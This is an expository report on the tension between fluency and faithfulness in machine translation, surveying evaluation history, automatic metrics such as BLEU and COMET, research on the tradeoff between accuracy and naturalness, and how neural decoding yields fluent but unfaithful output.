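# Fluency versus Faithfulness in Machine Translation as a Case of Proxy Objectives

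## What do fluency and faithfulness mean, and how are they measured?

Researchers judge machine translation, the use of software to translate text from one human language into another, on two main properties. Faithfulness is how fully and correctly a translation conveys the meaning of its source, and fluency is how grammatical and natural it seems to someone who reads it without the source. Most rating scales use "adequacy" or "accuracy" for faithfulness, and some papers use "naturalness" for fluency. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) notes that definitions differ slightly from author to author but share the same main idea.

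Any native speaker can judge fluency in seconds, but judging faithfulness takes a person who knows both languages, or at least a trusted translation to compare with. Developers cannot hire translators every time they want to know whether a change improved their system, so they optimize a cheaper measure that they hope will rise and fall with quality. Such a measure is called a proxy objective, and this report examines what happens to meaning when translation systems score well on one.

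Errors of meaning are still common. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) analysed 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model. An automatic judge found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of them and omitted or added content in 21.2%, though many of the problems may be slight. The team adds that such errors can rarely be detected from surface fluency.

### From intelligibility and fidelity to fluency and adequacy

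The distinction is at least sixty years old. An appendix to *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), describes an experiment from *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), in which Carroll separated the intelligibility of a translation from its fidelity to the sense of the original and called the two conceptually independent.

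Carroll took six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Raters scored single sentences for intelligibility, without seeing the original, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (reads like ordinary text). To measure fidelity, he had raters take in the meaning of the translation, then read the original and score how much it added. Half of the 36 raters knew no Russian and read a careful English translation in place of the original. A high score meant that the translation had left a lot out. Carroll reserved 9 for cases where the original "completely changes or reverses the meaning", and raters had to give it in those cases. A smooth sentence that is missing a "not" would therefore get a 9 on both scales, the best mark for intelligibility and the worst for fidelity.

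Such sentences were rare in his data. Averaged over sentences and raters, the two ratings were almost perfectly correlated, and they diverged for only a few sentences. This doesn't show that one rating is enough, because the machine translations of 1966 were poor in both respects, which left little room for the two properties to differ. They scored between 4.73 and 5.72 for intelligibility, while the human translations scored between 7.36 and 8.30.

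The modern terms became standard in the early 1990s, in evaluations that the US defence research agency DARPA (for some years ARPA) ran for its translation programme. In 1992 panels of professional translators graded the output, taking about 26 minutes a passage. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes a faster substitute that used raters who knew only English and took 11 minutes a passage for adequacy and four for fluency. According to *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994), the organisers cut an expert translation into fragments, mostly of 5 to 20 words, and adequacy raters scored from one to five how much of each fragment's meaning they could find in the machine's version. For fluency, raters scored each sentence of the machine's version from one to five as a piece of English, without seeing the expert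 translation. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) notes that they therefore did not know whether the content was accurate.

In a 1993 evaluation, fluency and adequacy ranked two systems differently. IBM's statistical system Candide and the older commercial system Systran translated the same French texts and were scored on a scale from 0 to 1. Candide scored higher on fluency, 0.580 to 0.540, but lower on adequacy, 0.670 to 0.743, so choosing the more fluent system would have meant choosing the one that conveyed less of the original meaning.

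### One sentence, four translations

A German medicine leaflet might contain the sentence "Der Patient darf die Tabletten nicht mit Alkohol einnehmen" ("The patient must not take the tablets with alcohol"). Because "darf" without "nicht" means "may", a system that drops "nicht" turns the prohibition into permission.

| English version | Fluent | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| The patient must not take the tablets with alcohol. | yes | yes |
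| The patient may take the tablets with alcohol. | yes | no |
| The patient must the tablets not with alcohol take. | no | yes |
| The patient may the tablets with alcohol take. | no | no |

An English speaker without the German text cannot tell which of the two fluent versions is correct, because both are grammatical and both could appear in a leaflet. Someone who knows about medicines may doubt the version that permits alcohol, but that doubt comes from knowing pharmacology and would disappear if the word were "milk" instead of "alcohol". The clumsy versions are safer in one respect, because bad English prompts a careful reader to check.

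Machine translation systems lose negations often enough in real output that error guidelines include them. *Critical error categories and examples*, a guide to serious translation mistakes, gives the example of a system that turned "Don't buy this product!" into "Do buy this product!"

### The chain of stand-ins

Developers want translations that preserve meaning. They use human ratings as a proxy for that, and metrics, which are programs that output a quality score, as a proxy for the ratings. They then tune a system until its output scores well on the metric. WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, makes the second proxy explicit in its metrics competition, where entrants have to predict human assessments, the "gold standard".

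Human raters can miss lost meaning because they skim, do not know the subject, or compare the output with a professional translation that has its own mistake. A single score for a whole text can also hide a serious error, since a leaflet with ninety-nine perfect sentences and one reversed warning has an excellent average. Raters also disagree with each other. When the Tencent Hunyuan Team had ten annotators score the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, the ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points.

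A metric trained on human ratings learns whatever correlated with high ratings in its training data, which may not be the preservation of meaning. It also has little basis for scoring output unlike anything in that data. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the widely used metric COMET, whose training data consist mostly of valid machine translations. For English to German, a real system scored 0.837 out of 1. Well-written German sentences unrelated to the source scored 0.373, and a file of empty lines scored 0.335, although the rating guidelines would require a zero.

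Tuning then exploits any remaining gaps between the metric and translation quality. Selecting or training a system for a high score rewards every real improvement that the metric detects, but also every mistake that it scores too highly. When the score rises and quality does not, this is metric gaming, even if nobody intended it.

### Three families of metrics

String-overlap metrics count the pieces of text that a translation shares with a reference, a translation (usually human) used as the standard of comparison. BLEU counts word sequences and chrF counts character sequences. Neither models meaning. In the tablets example, with the correct fluent version as the reference, the dangerous translation "The patient may take the tablets with alcohol" scores higher on shared word sequences than the clumsy but correct version. It shares five of its seven pairs of neighbouring words, against four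 of eight for the clumsy version, and three of its six runs of three words, against one of seven. These metrics also depend heavily on the reference. For its 2026 metrics competition, WMT announced references made by correcting machine output or by synthetic generation, which may bring some of a machine's phrasing into the standard.

Learned metrics are neural models trained to predict human ratings. The best known are COMET, BLEURT and MetricX. The reference-based version of COMET scores a translation using the source and a reference. Most of its training data come from direct assessment, in which a rater gives each translation one number from 0 to 100. The great advantage of a learned metric over string overlap is that it can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. Its weakness is that nobody can tell from inspecting the model which qualities of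 a translation raise the score.

Quality estimation scores a translation against its source, without a reference. CometKiwi is the standard learned example. Because quality estimation needs no human translation, developers can apply it to any text, and can use it during translation to choose among several candidates. General-purpose language models prompted to judge translations often work this way too. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) describes how the organisers of WMT's main translation task combine reference-based metrics with quality estimation, which should balance the different ways the two fail.

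### What a correlation with human judgment is worth

Researchers decide which metrics to trust by comparing their scores with human ratings, which is called meta-evaluation. A metric correlates with human judgment if its scores rise and fall with the ratings across a set of translations. Researchers can make this comparison for single passages or for whole systems, using each system's average score over many passages. For systems, the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the human ratings put in the same order. If people rank three systems A, B, C and the metric ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs. WMT now favours soft pairwise accuracy, which also compares how statistically certain each ordering is.

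The table gives this softer measure for the two most recent competitions. The 2025 figures come from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 figures come from the official results as reproduced in *Hy-MT3*. The languages changed between the years, so comparisons are mainly useful within a column.

| Kind of metric | Example | 2025 | 2026 |
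|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no reference | GPT-4.1; Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.849 | 0.924 |
| String overlap | chrF | 0.789 | 0.890 |
| Learned, with reference | COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.862 |
| Learned quality estimation | CometKiwi22 | 0.526 | 0.724 |

In 2025, chrF beat COMET, which surprised the organisers because learned metrics had done better in earlier years. They suspected that the cause was the harder, longer source texts and the wider range of languages, but did not reach a conclusion.

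Lavie and colleagues also included a deliberately handicapped metric that receives only the translation, without the source or a reference, so it cannot check meaning. It still scored 0.572, ahead of CometKiwi22, which does receive the source. (A second handicapped metric, which receives only the source, scored 0.509, so an uninformative metric scores about 0.5.) A metric can therefore correlate modestly with human judgment while measuring only how the output reads, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell whether a metric also measures faithfulness.

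The choice of translations also matters. Shayegh and colleagues split the expert error annotations from WMT's 2023 and 2024 data into adequacy errors and fluency errors. The two types of error favoured different systems in 26% to 33% of pairs, far from the near-perfect agreement Carroll found. The combined human score matched adequacy much more closely than fluency, with a pairwise accuracy of 0.96 against 0.76, largely because the systems differed more in adequacy. If the systems had differed mainly in fluency, judging metrics against that score would favour metrics that track fluency. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) shows that the balance between adequacy and fluency varies considerably between years and language pairs, and proposes reweighting the systems so that researchers can set that balance deliberately.

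All these figures come from scoring outputs after systems had produced them. A metric can be less reliable when it is also used to choose the outputs. Suppose a metric gives a translation's true quality plus an error of up to five points either way. Across translations whose quality runs from 20 to 90, these errors barely change the ranking, so the metric correlates very well with quality. Now suppose a system generates a hundred candidates for one sentence, all with true quality between 84 and 88, and keeps the top scorer. The metric is as accurate as before, but its errors now vary more than the quality does, so the winner is mostly the candidate whose error raises its score the most. Real errors are worse than random ones because they follow patterns. If a metric penalizes a missing "not" too lightly, every candidate that reads more smoothly without it consistently has an advantage. Goodhart's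 law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The 2025 results may show this effect. In an analysis of translation systems that "hill-climb" metrics, Lavie and colleagues recomputed the agreement scores on a selected subset of systems. COMET22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF barely moved, from 0.789 to 0.786. We would expect this pattern if developers had tuned some systems to COMET or related metrics, making COMET less reliable for evaluating those systems. Such tuning cannot fully explain why learned metrics performed poorly that year, since CometKiwi22 improved only from 0.526 to 0.551.

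## Does sounding natural cost accuracy?

A system's score on a metric sometimes falls when its output becomes more natural. The natural phrasing may lose some of the source's meaning, which would mean the two goals conflict. Or the metric may give low scores to good translations whose wording differs from the reference, in which case developers can raise the score by making the output worse. To tell which explanation is right, people have to compare the output with the source.

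In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) found a clear case of a misleading metric. They studied translationese, the features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in a language, such as simpler constructions and word order carried over from the source. They trained a classifier to tell original French from translated French, and used it to label the French half of their English–French training data. The system they trained on these data could translate in a natural or translationese style, depending on the label they gave it.

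| System | BLEU | Adequacy (6-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 43.9 | 4.51 |
| Translationese style | 44.6 | 4.67 |
| Natural style | 41.5 | 4.72 |

The adequacy raters saw only the source and the output, so the reference could not influence them. In other comparisons, which tested fluency without showing the source, raters chose the natural style in 30.7% of cases and the translationese style in 24.2%, with ties in the rest. The small gap in adequacy between the two styles may be due to chance, but the natural style was significantly more adequate than the system without labels. A developer who trusted BLEU would have picked the translationese style, which was less fluent and no more accurate. BLEU favored that style partly because the references were themselves translations and contained translationese.

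### The best accuracy at each level of naturalness

Riley's system had room to improve in both accuracy and naturalness. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue that even the best possible system faces a conflict between the two. They adapt a 2018 result by Blau and Michaeli about reconstructing data such as images.

Accuracy here is the negative of an average distance, so higher is better. The distance can be any function that measures how far an output is from a reference, the source, or both, and the average is taken over source texts and the outputs the system might produce. BLEU, chrF, COMET and CometKiwi all count as accuracy measures because each compares the output with a reference, the source, or both.

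Naturalness is minus the statistical distance between the distribution of a system's translations of randomly chosen source texts and the distribution of text native to the target language. Researchers might use newspaper articles originally written in that language as the native text. A perfect score is zero, which means that no critic can reliably tell a set of the system's translations from a set of native texts.

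A "translation system" that ignores its input and prints a random newspaper article would be perfectly natural and useless. The interesting question is how much accuracy is available at each level of naturalness, which Flamich and colleagues express as a function:

A(N) = the highest accuracy of any system whose naturalness is at least N.

They prove that A(N) never rises as N rises. A higher N is a stricter requirement, so fewer systems meet it, and the best of a smaller group cannot beat the best of the larger group that contains it.

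They also prove that the curve is concave, meaning that it lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose that one system on the curve has an accuracy of 90 and a naturalness of −4, and another has an accuracy of 80 and a naturalness of −2. If a coin flip decides which system translates each text, the average accuracy is 85. The naturalness is at least −3, because the proof assumes a distance measure for which a mixture is never further from native text than its two parts are on average. The mixture may be closer. For example, if one system uses "however" too often and the other too rarely, together they may use it about as often as native writers do. An accuracy of at least 85 is therefore possible at a naturalness of −3. The curve can thus get steeper as naturalness increases but never flatter, so the last improvements in naturalness reduce accuracy the most.

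Neither property proves that a conflict exists, since a flat line also never rises and is also concave. Flamich and colleagues use a separate argument to show that one does. The most accurate possible system is perfectly natural only if its outputs have exactly the same distribution as native text. If researchers choose the native text without regard to the source language, an exact match would be an extraordinary coincidence. This argument does not establish how large the mismatch is. They expect it to be mild for close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and larger for distant ones such as German and Japanese.

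### What the argument depends on

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps the information but sounds odd.

This example is a single sentence, but, as Flamich and colleagues point out, their theory doesn't define naturalness for single sentences. "My female teacher is nice" is grammatical, and someone with two teachers might well write it. But a system that wrote "female teacher" for every "Lehrerin" would be unnatural, because it would use the phrase far more often than English speakers do. The theory also allows many sentences to have a translation that is both perfectly accurate and fluent, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular fluent translation has lost accuracy.

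Naturalness and accuracy can conflict because languages differ in what they require a speaker to state. A translator who turns "my teacher" into German normally has to choose between "Lehrer" (male) and "Lehrerin" (female), and so may have to add a gender that the English leaves open. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue that several translations can be equally faithful in such cases, and that a reference translation records only one translator's choice. They also discuss "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves unclear whose proposal it was. If the target language can keep the ambiguity naturally, a translation that picks one reading without evidence from the context is less faithful, even if it reads well.

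The result also depends on choosing native text independently of the source. Flamich and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict disappears if researchers define native text as whatever the most accurate system produces. They reject this definition because the standard for natural English would then change with the language of the original. That is a good reason for style, but native texts also differ from translations in subject matter. English translations of German newspapers mention the Bundestag more often than newspapers written in English do. A critic could recognize the translations by their topics, so even an ideal translator would not achieve perfect naturalness.

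Riley and colleagues worried about the same problem with their classifier. It scored 0.81 out of 1 when they trained it on original French news and machine translations of English news. They then trained a version on French articles and the same articles translated into English and back, so that both kinds of text had the same content. That version scored 0.68. Differences in topic may explain part of the drop. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing native text from the same domain as the source, which the definition of naturalness allows.

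A second theorem by Flamich and colleagues largely avoids the objection because it takes human translations as the standard of naturalness. When a source text can be translated in more than one way, no metric can guarantee that its highest-scoring system will match the mix of translations people produce and still match it if the collection of texts changes slightly. Suppose translators use "begin" and "start" equally often. If the metric scores both words equally, a system that always writes "start" ties with one that matches the translators' mix. If it scores one word higher, the top system always uses that word. The translations lose variety, which readers may notice over a whole book, but each sentence can still be faithful.

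Their definition of accuracy is also broader than faithfulness. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated text. For German to English, the average COMET score was 0.890 with the correct texts, 0.846 with the wrong source and 0.428 with the wrong reference. Across all their examples, replacing the reference changed the score more than ten times as much as replacing the source. So if we measure accuracy with COMET, a system that loses accuracy by sounding more natural may mostly be losing similarity to a reference. The theorem applies to this loss and to loss of meaning, without distinguishing between them.

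### Evidence from the WMT24 systems

Flamich and colleagues looked for the conflict in data from WMT's 2024 competition. For each sentence of the English–German test, they generated 1,024 candidate translations with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored each candidate's accuracy with chrF or COMET, and its naturalness by how predictable the German was to another language model, Gemma 2. They then picked the candidate with the best weighted total of the two scores and repeated this with different weights. The average scores formed a falling, concave curve, which they present as confirmation of the theorem.

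The curve's shape is weak evidence, because choosing candidates by a weighted total of any two scores produces this shape unless the same candidates win on both. The plot does show that the accuracy metrics and the predictability score favour different candidates. As the authors note, it also makes the available combinations look better than they are, because the method picks the best candidate separately for every sentence. All the systems in the competition fell below the curve, and those that human judges rated highest were closest to it.

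The human ratings are more informative. WMT's annotators marked individual errors using the MQM protocol, and Flamich and colleagues divided these into accuracy errors and fluency errors. Among weaker systems, those with fewer errors of one kind also tended to have fewer of the other. Among the strongest, those with fewer of one kind tended to have more of the other, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. Part of this reversal comes from looking only at systems near the frontier, because if no system in a group beats another on both qualities, whichever is better on one must be worse on the other. Still, the absence of a clear winner on both is what we would expect if the conflict is real.

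The translation company Unbabel had tuned one of these systems to COMET. It dominated the automatic rankings, but human judges preferred other systems. Its adequacy score was strong and its fluency was weaker, so tuning to the metric probably made its output less natural. One system cannot establish a rule, but this one shows that a high metric score does not always come from smooth text with the wrong meaning.

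### Many translations of one sentence

Carroll's near-perfect correlation between intelligibility and fidelity seems hard to reconcile with any of this. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, offer an explanation. Simpson's paradox occurs when a relation that holds inside each group disappears or reverses once the groups are combined. These invented scores show how it works for translation:

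| Source sentence | Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 95 | 89 |
| Easy | B | 92 | 92 |
| Easy | C | 89 | 95 |
| Hard | D | 65 | 59 |
| Hard | E | 62 | 62 |
| Hard | F | 59 | 65 |

Among the translations of each sentence, accuracy falls by as much as fluency rises, so the correlation is −1. Across all six translations, the correlation is about +0.95 because the hard sentence lowers both scores by 30 points. A researcher who looked only at the combined figure would conclude that fluency and accuracy go together, even though a translator working on either sentence could improve one only by reducing the other.

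Lim and colleagues explain the negative relation using probabilities. They treat accuracy as p(x|y), the probability of the source x given the translation y, and fluency as p(y), the probability of the translation on its own. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a translation given its source is proportional to p(x|y) × p(y). A translator chooses among good candidates, for which this product is high and roughly equal, so a more fluent candidate must be less accurate.

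The explanation depends on comparing candidates of similar overall quality. Bad translations can be low on both factors, so including enough of them would hide the conflict. In simulations that used random numbers in place of text, Lim and colleagues found a stronger conflict when they kept only the top 10% of candidates. When they included all candidates, most simulated sources still showed a conflict in every setting except the simplest.

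They then tested real translations from three collections: studies of human translators, work by Russian learners, and WMT submissions. They measured fluency and accuracy with a translation model's probabilities. The two were negatively correlated for most individual sources but positively correlated over each whole collection, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.69. The positive correlations partly reflect length, since long sentences have lower probabilities on both measures.

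Human ratings, available for the learners and for WMT, also conflicted for most sources, but the results for whole collections were less clear. The correlation was 0.39 for WMT and −0.085 for the learners. The authors suggest that the learners' result may be a ceiling effect, because well over half of the sentences had the maximum rating for each quality. A more serious problem for the argument from probabilities is that the model's measure of conflict in each source had almost no correlation with the human measure, so the argument may not describe what human raters respond to.

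One of their examples gives a sense of scale. WMT systems translated "I issued you a refund of the book" into German in several ways, which human raters scored out of 25:

| German version | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen das Buch zurückerstattet. | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

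"Gab" ("gave") is less exact than a form of "ausstellen" ("issue"), while "stellte ... aus" belongs to formal writing. No version here gets full marks for both accuracy and fluency, but the conflict amounts to a couple of minor errors, at one point each. Replacing the first version with the second also improves accuracy without losing any fluency, so a negative correlation among candidates does not mean that every improvement in one score lowers the other.

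### How large the cost is

A larger study of novels also found a weak relation between fluency and faithfulness. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) analysed 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 source languages. They measured fluency with a classifier that estimates whether a paragraph was originally written in English. The classifier uses only parts of speech, so its estimates reflect sentence structure and not vocabulary. They measured faithfulness with CometKiwi.

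After adjusting for paragraph length, Griebel and Underwood found an overall correlation of −0.083 between fluency and CometKiwi scores. It was −0.078 for human translators, −0.051 for Google Translate and +0.013 for TranslateGemma, a recent translation model. These effects are tiny, and even they may not reflect lost meaning, since Griebel and Underwood suggest that CometKiwi may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source. Their fluency measure is also biased. The English novels used to train the classifier date from 1800 to 1930, so it may rate good modern prose as unnatural.

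If most systems are well below the frontier, developers should be able to make them more natural without making them less accurate, up to a point. In *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2024) tried this with English novels translated into Dutch. They trained a system to score well on both COMET and a classifier that distinguishes human from machine translations. They compared it with two older methods: labelling training data as original or translated, much as Riley and colleagues did, and choosing the candidate that most resembles original Dutch. In the table, a higher variety score means a richer vocabulary, and a lower MetricX score means fewer or milder predicted errors.

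| Translation | Word variety | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 96.0 | not scored |
| Ordinary system | 90.4 | 2.66 |
| Trained on both rewards | 93.3 | 2.63 |
| Labelled training data | 96.8 | 3.05 |
| Choosing the most Dutch-like candidate | 104.3 | 4.86 |

Training on both rewards closed about half of the gap in variety between machine and human translations, with no loss on MetricX. The older methods increased variety further but scored worse. This fits a pattern in which accuracy barely falls at first, then falls faster as training pushes harder for naturalness, although the methods also differ in other ways.

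Some of the loss was lost meaning, as when the system with labelled data translated "community hikes" as "gemeenschapsfietsen", or "community bicycles". Lai and colleagues did not run a large human evaluation, so we cannot say how much of the rest was lost meaning and how much was correct but unfamiliar wording. Riley's experiment is a reason for caution, because a similar method lowered the metric score even though human raters found the translations more adequate.

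### Which quality the metrics track

When adequacy and fluency conflict, a metric can reward either one. People often assume that metrics favour fluency, since modern systems produce such smooth text. Shayegh and colleagues tested this on the 26% to 33% of WMT system pairs in which one system is more adequate and the other more fluent. Whichever system a metric ranks higher in these pairs shows which quality the metric favours.

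The table gives the share of these pairs in which each score ranked the more adequate system higher. FluencyX is a metric that Shayegh and colleagues trained only on fluency errors, and Gemma 3 is a language model, used here to score how predictable the translation is. Neither receives the source text. The last column comes from an artificial set of systems, explained below.

| Score | Real systems | Balanced set |
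|---|---|---|
| Combined human score | 86% | 74% |
| CometKiwi XXL | 78% | 73% |
| CometKiwi | 72% | 76% |
| BLEU | 71% | 59% |
| chrF | 71% | 65% |
| COMET | 67% | 73% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 | 38% | 47% |
| FluencyX | 22% | 44% |

Averaged over five data sets, all the standard metrics leaned toward adequacy, the COMET family more than MetricX. Each data set has between 17 and 38 disagreeing pairs, and the separate results are noisy. On English–Spanish in 2024, for example, COMET agreed with adequacy in only 48% of the pairs and BLEU in 43%. The overall preference for adequacy is credible because it also appears in two other analyses by the same authors, but the exact order of the metrics is less certain.

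WMT's method of testing metrics favours those that lean toward adequacy, because the combined human ranking mostly follows adequacy. Shayegh and colleagues separate two possible causes of this pattern. Annotators may treat adequacy errors as more serious, which is a judgment about quality that they do not try to correct. The systems in the competition may also differ more in adequacy than in fluency. To isolate this second cause, they took the ratio of the differences between systems to the variation within each system's output, which cancels out the effect of heavier penalties. Adequacy still varied much more between systems, with a ratio of 38.5 compared with 7.7 for fluency.

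They then built the balanced set by rearranging existing translations. For each sentence, they gave the most adequate translation to one artificial system, the next most adequate to another, and so on, so the systems differed sharply in adequacy. They did the same for fluency and combined the two groups. Although the metrics, translations and error marks were unchanged, CometKiwi XXL fell from first to seventh of 13 metrics in pairwise accuracy, and a version of MetricX that the researchers had trained rose from seventh to third. A developer who chooses a metric by its WMT ranking therefore also adopts a preference between adequacy and fluency, and that preference depends partly on which systems entered.

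These results rule out the simple claim that standard metrics reward fluency at the expense of meaning, at least for comparisons between whole systems, but they do not show that metrics ignore fluency. CometKiwi XXL and MetricX-24 still ranked the more fluent but less adequate system higher in 22% and 36% of the disputed pairs, respectively. Shayegh and colleagues also compared translations of the same source that differed in adequacy score but not fluency score, and the reverse. One penalty point changed the MetricX-24 score by 0.379 for adequacy and 0.257 for fluency, so adequacy had only about one and a half times the effect of fluency. Flamich and colleagues likewise found that, as systems improve, the scores of learned metrics keep rising with fluency for longer than those of BLEU and chrF.

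These results come from ordinary system output, so they do not show how a metric behaves when it is used to choose the output from many candidates, as in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The adequacy scores also depend on how annotators mark errors. If annotators mark free but idiomatic wording as mistranslation, a metric can match their scores by favouring literal translations.

A metric can lean toward adequacy simply because it is insensitive to fluency, without being good at detecting lost meaning. BLEU is the best example. It agreed with adequacy in 71% of the disputed pairs, more often than COMET did, although it never uses the source. But when one system was better on both qualities, BLEU identified it only 74% of the time, compared with 90% for COMET and 94% for MetricX-24.

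## Why do neural systems produce fluent text that departs from the source?

A translation system can produce fluent sentences with the wrong meaning even if nobody has tuned it to a metric. The causes are what the system learns to predict during training and how it selects one output from many possible ones.

### From two probabilities to one

The first statistical systems kept fluency and faithfulness apart. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, proposed that a computer translating a French sentence f should look for the English sentence e with the highest value of

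P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor is called the language model and the second the translation model. Lim and colleagues used them for fluency and accuracy, respectively, and maximizing their product again means finding the most probable translation. Engineers call this a noisy-channel model because it treats the French sentence as an English message that was garbled in transmission.

In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993) translate French into English using models of the probability of French given English. They explain that these translation models gave most of their probability to strings that are not grammatical French. This does no harm, because the French sentence is fixed and the system only compares English candidates. A model of English given French with the same flaw would give most of its probability to ungrammatical English.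 The system multiplies the translation model's probability by a language model's. The translation model favours any English string with the right words in roughly the right places, while the language model favours grammatical strings, whether or not they have anything to do with the French.

In 1990 Brown and colleagues also tested a language model by itself. They took 38 English sentences of fewer than 11 words, jumbled the words of each, and had the model find the most probable order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and preserved the meaning of another eight. It got the other six wrong, turning "In our organization research has two missions", for example, into "In our missions research organization has two". A model of English with no access to the French can therefore determine much of the word order of a short sentence, though sometimes incorrectly.

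Separating the factors did not guarantee faithful output. IBM's Candide, which grew out of this work, beat Systran on fluency in 1993 but lost to it on adequacy. But later statistical systems gave each factor an adjustable weight, so developers could increase the translation model's weight if a system produced fluent but inaccurate English.

Neural systems, which replaced statistical ones in the second half of the 2010s, have no such weights. A single network computes the probability of a translation y of a source x one word at a time:

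P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

At each step, the network takes the source and the translation so far (the prefix) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network to make the next token of a human translation as probable as possible.

The next word is often predictable from the prefix. After "The patient must not take the tablets with", "alcohol" and "food" are both good guesses even without seeing the German. A well-trained system uses the source to choose between them. If the network has learned little about the source word, its probabilities must still add up to 1, and it assigns them largely according to the prefix. The output is then a word that fits the English sentence but may not match the German.

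Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compare two translations of a German phrase meaning that the police closed in on someone. The verb, "einkesselte", did not occur in their training data. Their statistical system copied it and produced "police einkesselte him". Their neural system split it into four fragments and produced "police stabbed him". An English reader would see that the first translation needs checking, but not the second.

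### How much each word depends on the source

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured this balance directly in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. Their method starts from the score of the word the network rates most probable and traces it backwards through the layers. At each layer it divides the score among the inputs according to their contributions, keeping the total constant. Every source word and prefix word ends up with a share of the prediction, and the shares add up to 1.

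They applied the method to an English–French system trained on a million sentence pairs. The first word depends entirely on the source because there is no prefix yet. After that, the source contributes a smaller share to each word as the translation gets longer. This decline is not a fault in itself, because later in a sentence there is less doubt about which source words remain to be translated and more earlier text for the next word to agree with.

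They then replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share dropped sharply at every position, even when the false prefix was a single token. One wrong word may therefore be enough to make a system continue its own text instead of translating.

A likely cause is exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. During training the prefix always comes from a human translation, so the network isn't trained to continue after a mistake. In use, the prefix is the network's own output, which may contain mistakes. Voita and colleagues tried replacing 10% of the prefix words with random words during training and, separately, training the network on complete translations it had generated itself. Both methods increased the source's contribution to predictions, and the second did so more strongly when the prefix was false.

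More training data also increased the source's share. Within a single training run, that share first fell and then rose, which would make sense if a network learns to continue French text before it learns to translate.

These experiments have two limits. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) points out that a random prefix forces an artificial error, so the results may not apply to errors that systems make unprompted. A large share for the source also does not guarantee a correct translation, since a system can depend heavily on a source word and still mistranslate it.

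### Choosing the most probable translation

The network only supplies probabilities, so a decoding procedure has to turn them into a translation. For years, the standard aim was to find the most probable translation.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word at every step until it reaches an end-of-sentence marker. It can miss more probable sentences that begin with a less likely word. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "A" has 0.4, and their best continuations have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a sentence with probability 0.30, although the best sentence starting with "A" has 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial translations at once. At each step it extends all of them with every possible word and keeps the most probable few. The number it keeps is the beam size, and a beam size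 of two would have found the more probable sentence here.

Beam search can still miss the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a program that always finds it. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the program can abandon any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German system.

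| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Missed the most probable output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the source sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. In a larger and better system, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable remaining translations were only slightly longer than that limit.

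Part of the reason is that a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of about 0.0008. If the network gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the sentence immediately, the empty output scores higher. The same arithmetic favours leaving out a phrase, because every omitted word is one factor fewer. A sentence that lacks one clause can still be fluent, which makes the error less obvious than an empty output.

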